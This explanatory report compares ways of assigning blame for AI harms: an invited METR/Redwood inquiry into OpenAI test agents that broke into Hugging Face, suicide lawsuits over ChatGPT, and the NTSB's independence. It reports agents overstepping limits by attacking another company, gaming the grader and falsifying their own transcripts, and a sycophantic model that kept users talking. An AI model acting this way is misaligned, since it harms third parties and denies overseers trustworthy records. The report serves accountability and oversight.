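| Agents acted against their instructions | Yes |
| Impossible tasks | Yes |
| Reduced safeguards | Only to record what was switched off |
| Training that rewarded similar behaviour | No |
| Weak containment | Only to record the order of events |
| Corporate negligence | No |

OpenAI requested the question about the test's design. The question was sensible and the answer was yes, but it was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame to someone else. The excluded questions could only have shifted blame towards OpenAI or cleared it.

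OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. To guard against misuse of this power, Wijk and colleagues stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the investigators could have changed the statement to warn readers without revealing what was hidden. Other investigators should copy this clever device. However, the statement covers only the investigators' conclusions, so it gives no warning about important facts on questions they were not allowed to ask.

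Most of the redactions that the report mentions concern trade secrets. OpenAI removed some details of how it trained the main model. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

### What the later visits changed

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts the company had selected, received about 200 more, and got the full contents of the message board late on the last day. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

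After the second visit, the investigators wrote that their transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that they could verify. They already had some of these, and ended up with about 1,300 in total, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

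The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, misrepresented what the agent had done. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated grader, and only rarely that they wanted to fool people.

This matters for any future dispute because investigators usually treat logs as their most reliable evidence. A log that an agent can alter is closer to a suspect's statement, and investigators need to compare it with records the agent could not reach, such as those of the company it attacked. They also have to admit, as Wijk and colleagues do, that a search will catch crude falsifications more easily than good ones.

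OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors used logs other than these transcripts. The investigators could not check this because they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their terms did not include confirming its claims.

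The two reports also differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as seeking solutions to their tasks. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed mainly interested in how the test was graded, and roughly 30% in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained them. It did not, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

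Those percentages are rough. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule that out. Another company's model would have been a better choice if OpenAI's security rules allowed it.

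### A good precedent or too little independence

METR had already described what a full investigation would need, in a proposal it published soon after OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

| METR's standard | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
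| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | A little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | No, because training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, training without parts of the data to see what changes | No |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, plus time for drafting |

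By this standard, the investigation could establish much of what the agents did but not the root cause of their behaviour. The investigators acknowledge this and call their answers preliminary.

The investigators nevertheless think the exercise set an excellent precedent. They got access while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, they saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and staff answered their questions during a very busy period. No American law clearly required OpenAI even to report the break-in, so the realistic alternative that summer was probably only the company's own account.

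The way the data grew supports their case. Each time, the investigators wrote down what was missing, and OpenAI had to choose between supplying it and letting the public read about the gap. A company that wants people to believe a report has good reason to fill such gaps. Outsiders therefore have some influence even without legal powers, provided they can publish their terms and limitations, as OpenAI had agreed at the start.

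Critics argue that the terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI defined the period, had to approve the questions, controlled the data and could cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Critics say that nobody in most other industries would call this an independent inquiry, and that OpenAI gets the publicity of one without the scrutiny.

The investigators' own report contains the best evidence for this view. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders. They say these concerns affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few investigators are so frank, but a reader still cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

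OpenAI's later use of the report also bears out some of the critics' fears. When California sued the company, a spokesperson listed its publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it had taken (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The statement was accurate, but the suit is about whether OpenAI's safeguards and supervision were adequate, which the independent report did not cover.

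Both sides are right about different things. The investigators' findings about what the agents did deserve a lot of trust, because they include many details that embarrass OpenAI and differ from the company's version in at least two places. The report contains almost nothing on whether OpenAI was at fault, and nobody should cite it for either answer. The investigation sets a good precedent if the next company is expected to offer at least this much, and preferably more. It will have made things worse if companies come to treat six days and seven agreed questions as the normal response to a serious incident.

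An investigation by invitation also happens only if the company wants one. The invited investigators could not ask whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Xinhua reports that California's attorney general, who can demand answers, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Supporters of a permanent federal AI investigator want a body that could ask such questions without an invitation.

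### The political response

Politicians began to assign blame before either report was out. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and its senior Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which the committee's Democrats posted (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)), the two expressed concern that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice.

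Three days later, fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They blamed OpenAI for releasing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They wanted the company to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

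They also listed eleven kinds of record that OpenAI had to preserve, including its internal reviews and any earlier complaints about safeguards. This was probably the most useful part of the letter, because such records show what people knew before the break-in and the outside investigators' terms did not cover them. The letter was less reliable on the agents' aims. Its signatories drew on press reports and wrote that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, which was at best part of the explanation.

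Steve Marshall, one of the fifteen, went further on 24 August, when he announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' findings appeared two days later.

MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter from a coalition led by the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. The coalition called on the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, with outside auditors, into how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate. The METR and Redwood team could not address most of these questions.

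On 10 September, two senators wrote separately to Altman. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about OpenAI's models, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

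Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means an interference with rights shared by a whole community. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

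### Whether the parties disagreed about the cause

Republican and Democratic officials hardly disagreed about the cause. Both blamed the same company for poor controls and poor supervision. In the terms used for other incidents, both chose deployment fault and added negligence. They differed mostly over what to do next. The fifteen Republicans wanted a type of test to stop, Van Hollen wanted federal agencies to have access, and Bonta wanted a judge to supervise changes.

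This fits the research on party loyalty but tests it only weakly. These are statements by officials, and nobody seems to have measured how Republican and Democratic voters assigned blame. OpenAI had also admitted that its agents did it, which left less room for disagreement.

The officials also have professional reasons to favour the same answer. An attorney general needs a defendant that a court can order to change, which means a company rather than a model. A fault in the model is of little use to a prosecutor unless it can be traced to someone's decision. The parties' agreement is therefore not strong evidence that weak supervision mattered more than, say, training.

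OpenAI and its critics in both parties disagree mainly about whether the incident was foreseeable. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices.

OpenAI's own timeline supports Bonta's view of the general risk. All three parts of the supposedly rare combination had appeared together in May, when agents had tasks they could not complete, kept trying, and began leaving each other notes. That month, agents also used Hugging Face login details they had found online. By early July, the company knew that agents taking the same hacking test had compromised the service that was supposed to contain them.

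The timeline does not establish who understood this at the time. OpenAI reconstructed many of the May events only after the break-in. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although staff had come across one in both May and June. If nobody passed those warnings on, the company was badly organised, but if managers received them and restarted the tests anyway, the charge of recklessness is much stronger. Unlike the agents' transcripts, the staff's emails and messages might settle this, and Bonta can ask the court to make OpenAI hand them over.

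## When courts decide: deaths after conversations with chatbots

A bereaved family can also ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over internal messages. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide for months. His parents blame the chatbot's design, while OpenAI points to his earlier illness and says he misused the product. No court has yet decided who is right. (People in crisis in the United States can call or text 988.)

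### Two readings of the same conversations

The Raines allege that the model was at fault. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their law firm Edelson PC, argues that ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI had designed it to and that the design was dangerous. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, stored personal details, imitated human warmth, agreed readily and kept conversations going. According to the family, it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his relatives and gave him information that helped him plan his death.

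Much of the argument concerns OpenAI's written rules for its models:

- From July 2022, the rules told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI told the model to let people who discussed suicide "feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. The model was still not to encourage self-harm.
- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

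The family says Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. But this compares one person before and after a change, so it can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of a worsening illness, which may also lead someone to talk to a chatbot more.

The evidence about testing is stronger. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% when they held a longer conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. These facts show a weakness in ordinary use, but they do not show that Adam would have lived without it.

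OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI cited Adam's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot. It also said he was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

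The company's other defence is that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the filing as quoted by Futurism.

These two defences are hard to reconcile. If Adam would have died without ChatGPT, his misuse of it did not cause his death. Arguing that his misuse did cause it implies that what the chatbot wrote made a difference. But defendants can argue incompatible positions in the alternative, and OpenAI introduced its misuse argument with "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", so neither defence is necessarily the company's considered view of what happened.

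Earlier illness also doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because both could pass the but-for test. The illness is still relevant, because it makes it more likely that Adam would have died anyway. The 100 referrals are relevant too, because they show that a safeguard often worked. But the family says Adam and the chatbot came to exchange more than 650 messages a day, and the number of referrals doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote when he was in most danger. Clinicians who did not know which side was paying them could read the whole history, identify the moments of greatest danger and judge the replies.

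Most people cannot read the full chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted "selective portions" of them, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

### Where the case stands

Other families asked the court to handle their suits together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases and paused them until a new judge took over. During the pause, neither side could file motions to force the other to disclose evidence.

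Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 suits by 1 December.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free it from the stricter standards of product liability law. It has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online companies from liability for what others post (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). Either argument could defeat claims without anyone deciding what caused a death. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most claims proceed in a similar case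 against another chatbot company, Character.AI (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*), but her ruling does not bind the court in San Francisco.

### General and specific causation

If the cases survive those arguments, negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a Minnesota law journal. In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts usually divide causation into general causation, which means that the exposure can raise the risk of this kind of harm, and specific causation, which means that it did so for this person. A family normally has to prove both.

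Studies of large groups can help with general causation. They often report a relative risk (RR), which is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. If an RR reflects a real causal effect, it gives the share of cases among exposed people that are in excess of what would have happened otherwise:

excess share = (RR − 1) / RR

The figures below are invented and assume 10 deaths a year per 100,000 people without exposure.

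| RR | Deaths per 100,000 with exposure | Extra deaths | Excess share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1 / 2 = 50% |

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Some American courts have therefore looked for a relative risk (RR) above 2, which would put the excess share above half. But the excess share is not automatically the probability that the exposure caused a particular death.

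An average relative risk (RR) can hide large differences between users. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on 90% of its users and multiplies the risk of death by six for the other 10%, and both groups start with the same risk. The average RR is 1.5 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6), so the excess share is 33%. But the share is 83% (5/6) for a death in the vulnerable group and zero for a death in the other group, so a court that applied 33% to every death would be wrong in each case.

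A chatbot might also prevent some deaths and cause others. If ten people would have died without it, and it steered four of them to help in time but contributed to four deaths that would not otherwise have happened, the total would still be ten. The RR would be 1 and the excess share zero, even though the chatbot had caused four of the ten deaths. The formula can also miss deaths that the exposure hastened but that would have happened later in the same year anyway.

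So relative risk alone can't settle whether a company is responsible in a particular case. Lawyers also need evidence about the individual, and chatbot cases have an unusual amount of it. A chat history shows what the user wrote, what the model answered and when, whereas a factory worker's lungs contain no record of each day's exposure.

### The evidence on crises and delusions

The main evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't include an estimate of the relative risk of suicide among chatbot users. Much of it appears in The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

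| Evidence | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper investigation, 2025 | Reporters looked for cases | Nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; 9 went to hospital and 3 died |
| OpenAI and MIT, published March 2025 | Survey of more than 4,000 users, and a month-long study of 981 people | The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average; voice mode made no difference |
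| OpenAI, after August 2025 | Statistical sample of conversations | 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania; 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
| Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, October 2025 | Compared replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o | GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems |

The individual cases are good reason to investigate, but they don't show how common such crises are, and some of the crises might have happened anyway. The study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more systematic, but its finding about heavy use is a correlation. Heavy use may make people feel worse, or people who feel worse may talk to a chatbot for longer. Neither part of the study measured suicides.

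OpenAI's usage figures have attracted attention because 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. That number is useful for estimating how many people need a safe reply, but it cannot show cause because there is no comparison group. If 0.07% of similar people who did not use ChatGPT showed the same signs, the relative risk would be 1; if only 0.035% did, it would be 2. People in distress may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, which would raise the figure even if the product did no harm. Some clinicians, however, told the *Times* that OpenAI may be understating the danger, since 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

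The figures are also of little use in Adam's case, because OpenAI took its sample months after he died and after it had released GPT-5, a different model.

The comparison of the two models helps the families more, because it suggests that a safer design was possible. But the psychiatrists assessed the models' replies, not what happened to users. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. One of the newer suits may test how much the improvements achieved. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* tells the story of Charbel Habib's family. His 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Habib alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversations nor alerted emergency services.

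### Warnings about an over-agreeable version

OpenAI may hold better evidence on general causation than anyone has published. In April 2025 it was preparing the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattering users too much. According to the *Times*, the company ran A/B tests, giving candidate versions to different groups of users and comparing their responses. Users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH "felt off" because it validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and decided two days later to return to a version from late March. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, which suggests that the March version had a milder form of the same problem.

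HH cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before its release. The March version could have affected only his last weeks. The warning is evidence of how OpenAI weighed safety against popularity, which is relevant to negligence, but it is of little use in determining what caused this death.

The A/B tests could be more useful. If OpenAI assigned users to versions at random, as companies normally do, distressed users should have been about equally common in every group. Researchers could search the stored conversations for signs of crisis and compare the groups. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.105% in the share of users showing such signs, they would need about 112,000 users in each group, a small number for a company of OpenAI's size. Deaths are much rarer, so detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 a year would require following about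 785,000 people in each group for a full year, and the company would not hear of most deaths.

Nobody should run a new test of a version they suspect is dangerous, but a court could order OpenAI to produce the results of past tests. Those tests would compare one version of ChatGPT with another, rather than with no chatbot at all. That is arguably the better comparison for a defective design claim, since the families say OpenAI should have built a safer ChatGPT.

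### When misuse is foreseeable

American product law generally expects manufacturers to design for misuse they can foresee. People stand on chairs, so a chair should bear a standing adult. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that courts are now asking about foreseeable misuse, warnings, default settings and alternative designs for AI, as they already do for other products.

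Lawler lists the terms of use that OpenAI cites against the Raines. One requires users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Breaking this rule is relevant to causation only if asking for consent would have changed what happened. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so his parents might well have agreed.

OpenAI's terms also forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This is a weak defence, because the company clearly expected people to break the rule. It had written instructions for how the model should respond when they did, so it cannot easily call the situation unforeseeable. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, made a similar point to reporters, saying that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

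The ban on getting around safeguards gives OpenAI a better argument. If a user disguised a request so well that a careful person would also have been fooled, the safeguard may have worked as well as anyone could expect. The failure looks much more like a fault in the model if an obvious excuse was enough, or if earlier messages had contained many signs of danger. The transcripts should help to show which it was, and whether Adam or ChatGPT first suggested the workaround.

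None of these breaches would by itself rule out OpenAI as a cause. Terms of service are a contract about permitted use, and breaching them does not change what the model wrote or how it affected the reader. California courts can reduce damages to reflect a victim's share of the fault, so a breach may lower what a company pays.

The misuse defence is more persuasive when a user sets out to harm somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts are often reluctant to blame a supplier for another person's deliberate crime, but OpenAI's liability should still depend on what the gunman told ChatGPT.

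### The suits by nine states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Republican attorney general also named Altman as a defendant (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026) and has opened a criminal investigation of the company (Rinkerman, 2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Seven of their attorneys general are Republicans (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) and one is a Democrat (Arizona). The group can reasonably be described as either partisan or bipartisan. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) finds "a notable partisan cast" in the list, while Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) calls the effort bipartisan.

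The imbalance doesn't show that Democrats accept OpenAI's account. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over similar concerns in 2023, so officials of both parties have blamed a technology company for harm to children. California's Democratic attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but that suit was over the Hugging Face break-in.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states behind the eight October suits share the same outside lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits therefore shouldn't be counted as eight separate judgments about ChatGPT. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

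A state that alleges deception can generally win penalties by showing that a company misled consumers, without showing that the product caused any particular death. A victory for Iowa or Arizona would therefore not settle the Raines' case, although many people would probably take it as proof that ChatGPT kills. Likewise, OpenAI's statements about safety could have been misleading even if the Raines lost on specific causation.

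Some of the states' demands go beyond chatbots and children. According to Xinhua, some states want the courts to restrict work on self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models share human values. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

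### What lawsuits bring out and what they hide

A lawsuit gives a family powers that the invited investigators at OpenAI did not have. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must disclose relevant evidence, lawyers can demand documents about design and testing. They can also question employees under oath, which makes lying a crime. The Raines could ask for tests of long conversations, messages about the rule changes of 2024 and 2025, and records of who saw the automated warnings about Adam's messages. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal debates comes from former employees and anonymous sources, and sworn testimony could confirm or correct it.

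Evidence from one case can also help in another. The Raines' lawyers cite a June 2025 transcript from a copyright suit, in which OpenAI described training its models to stop when an answer would be harmful. They use it to argue that the company could have ended Adam's conversations too. Chambers notes that a company may face extensive discovery even in a case it wins, so a failed suit can still give families information.

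Much of the evidence produced in discovery may stay private. Courts can seal medical records and chats, often for good reasons, and companies ask for the same protection for trade secrets. Fear of lawsuits also makes people less candid, which is partly why some countries keep accident investigators' reports out of court.

The public learns even less from settlements. If OpenAI paid the Raines to end their case, there would probably be no finding on cause, and the documents might never become public. Outsiders could not infer much from the payment either. A company may pay because it was at fault, or because it fears that jurors will sympathize with the family and award a very large sum. Chambers points out that pressure to settle can come from the unpredictability of juries rather than the likelihood of losing.

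Both sides are also trying to win. The Raines' lawyers write in one part of their complaint that the May 2024 rules replaced refusals with an instruction to keep talking, and in another that the same rules commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. Both could be true if the model was meant to discuss suicide but withhold instructions for it, but either passage alone would mislead a reader. In their request to combine the cases, lawyers for other families stated as fact that chatbots "can cause psychosis", although the court has yet to decide that question of general causation. OpenAI's lawyers publicised how many times ChatGPT had recommended help, but not the replies that the Raines consider most dangerous.

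Lawyers also choose which families to represent, and prefer those with clear records and serious harm. The 33 cases therefore cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a death, no matter how many succeed. If Judge Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines' product liability claims could end before a jury hears any evidence about why Adam died.

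## How independent accident boards are protected and where protection fails

An accident board's job is to find out why somebody died, whereas a court can dismiss a case without finding out. A board can also start work without a plaintiff, a defendant or a legal claim. Its findings can embarrass airlines, manufacturers and the government that appoints its members, so lawmakers gave the best-known boards protection against all three. In the United States, the protections against companies have held up fairly well, but those against the president have largely disappeared since 2025.

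### The international rules

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings.

The annex also requires investigators to be independent of the aviation regulator, which might otherwise clear itself. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, but the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative and comment on the draft report. A country whose comments are rejected can have them attached to the final report. This makes it harder for a host government to blame a foreign pilot or manufacturer unopposed.

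Investigators must also use cockpit recordings and witness statements only for the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future inquiries. This gives witnesses some reason to be candid. If the final report takes more than a year, the country should publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. A similar rule would have made it harder for the Pentagon to stay silent about Minab for so long.

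ICAO cannot punish a country that ignores these rules, and a country can formally declare that its practice differs. The annex also covers only civil aircraft. Investigators' protection therefore depends mostly on national law.

### How the NTSB is built

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil air accident in the United States and selected road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. It cannot fine anyone or change a rule.

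| Protection | Pressure it resists | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence from the Department of Transportation | A regulator protecting itself | The board can only recommend changes |
| Five members, at most three from one party | A verdict that suits one party | A president can leave the other party's seats empty |
| Five-year terms, with removal only for misconduct or neglect | Threats of dismissal | A federal judge has ruled that it cannot bind the president |
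| Subpoena power | Refusal to hand over evidence | The evidence has to exist |
| Public votes | Quiet rewriting of a draft | Staff write the draft before the members meet |
| A ban on using its reports in damages suits | Companies' fear of helping the people who sue them | The ban does not cover criminal cases |

The public vote is a useful protection. Members and staff discussed the draft report together for the first time at the meeting on the 2025 Washington collision, according to *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). A member who wants to soften a finding at that stage has to propose it in front of reporters and bereaved families.

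A federal law, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Under the board's rules, this ban does not cover its investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. A widow suing an airline can therefore show a jury the maintenance records and the flight data, but not the board's opinion of what caused the crash. This gives companies less reason to fight over the wording of that opinion.

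No agency could employ a specialist in every aircraft and engine, so the NTSB lets companies, unions and other agencies join an investigation as "parties". They supply engineers and data and may suggest findings, but they may not send lawyers or insurers and do not write the analysis. This creates a clear conflict of interest, because a manufacturer's engineers help collect evidence that could seriously harm their employer. They also learn the facts long before the victims' families, who cannot be parties.

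The board's main sanction is to exclude a company from all or part of an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly stressed the driver's inattention while the investigation was still open. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information after a Boeing executive discussed the inquiry into a door plug that blew out in flight.

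These sanctions punish talking to the press. They do less to stop an engineer from quietly steering colleagues away from a design flaw, and the board depends on rival parties to notice that. A pilots' union, for instance, has a strong reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots. Still, the company takes part only with the investigators' permission, whereas the investigators at OpenAI needed the company's permission and had to agree their questions with it.

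### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The next day, President Trump suggested that diversity hiring at the FAA, the aviation regulator, was to blame. When a reporter asked how he could know, he replied that he had common sense. Others blamed a shortage of air traffic controllers.

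The NTSB took a year to reach its conclusions. In January 2026 it approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them addressed to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The probable cause, the board's formal finding, begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, as quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). KEYT reports that it also includes the FAA's failure to regularly review its routes and data and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists three more elements: too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, the controller's high workload, and inadequate oversight by the Army.

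Investigators who wanted to blame individuals would have had plenty of material. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a stretch of the route with a 200-foot ceiling. Its crew twice told the controller they had the jet in sight. The controller was handling aeroplanes and helicopters at once, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequency. He told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes earlier.

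*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reproduces the board's analysis of why the people involved acted as they did. The controller said that the jet was "circling" to another runway, but the word did not reach the helicopter. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked most of the instruction. The controller expected the crew to keep clear because they had said they would, and because crews usually did.

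Several of these factors probably pass the but-for test. The board put the route first because it made the others deadly. If helicopters can fly directly beneath landing aircraft at night and rely on their pilots to see the traffic, a pilot will eventually look at the wrong set of lights.

The findings also undercut the president's account, without relying on any argument about hiring policy. Diversity hiring could have caused the collision only by putting someone unfit for the job in the tower. The board found that the supervisor and controllers were properly qualified, and that the supervisor and the two controllers most closely involved were medically fit and unlikely to have been tired. The findings undercut the rival explanation, understaffing, almost as much. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but enough were present that night to staff the helicopter and aeroplane positions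 separately, and the supervisor chose not to.

The controllers' qualifications show only that they met the FAA's standard, not that the standard was high enough. But blaming hiring policy for the collision would still require evidence that a better controller would have prevented it and that the policy was the reason a better one was not there, and Trump offered no evidence of either.

This tested the board's independence because the FAA answers to the president's transport secretary, and the Army to the president. But the dangerous route had existed for years under presidents of both parties, so neither party had much to lose from the finding. The government had also conceded liability to victims' families in court in December 2025, before the board voted. A finding that blamed a decision by the sitting president would be a harder test.

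### What Congress did with the findings

Members of both parties accepted the board's account and then argued for most of 2026 about the remedy. They disagreed mainly about ADS-B In, equipment that receives the position signals most aircraft must already broadcast. The board's simulation showed that ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

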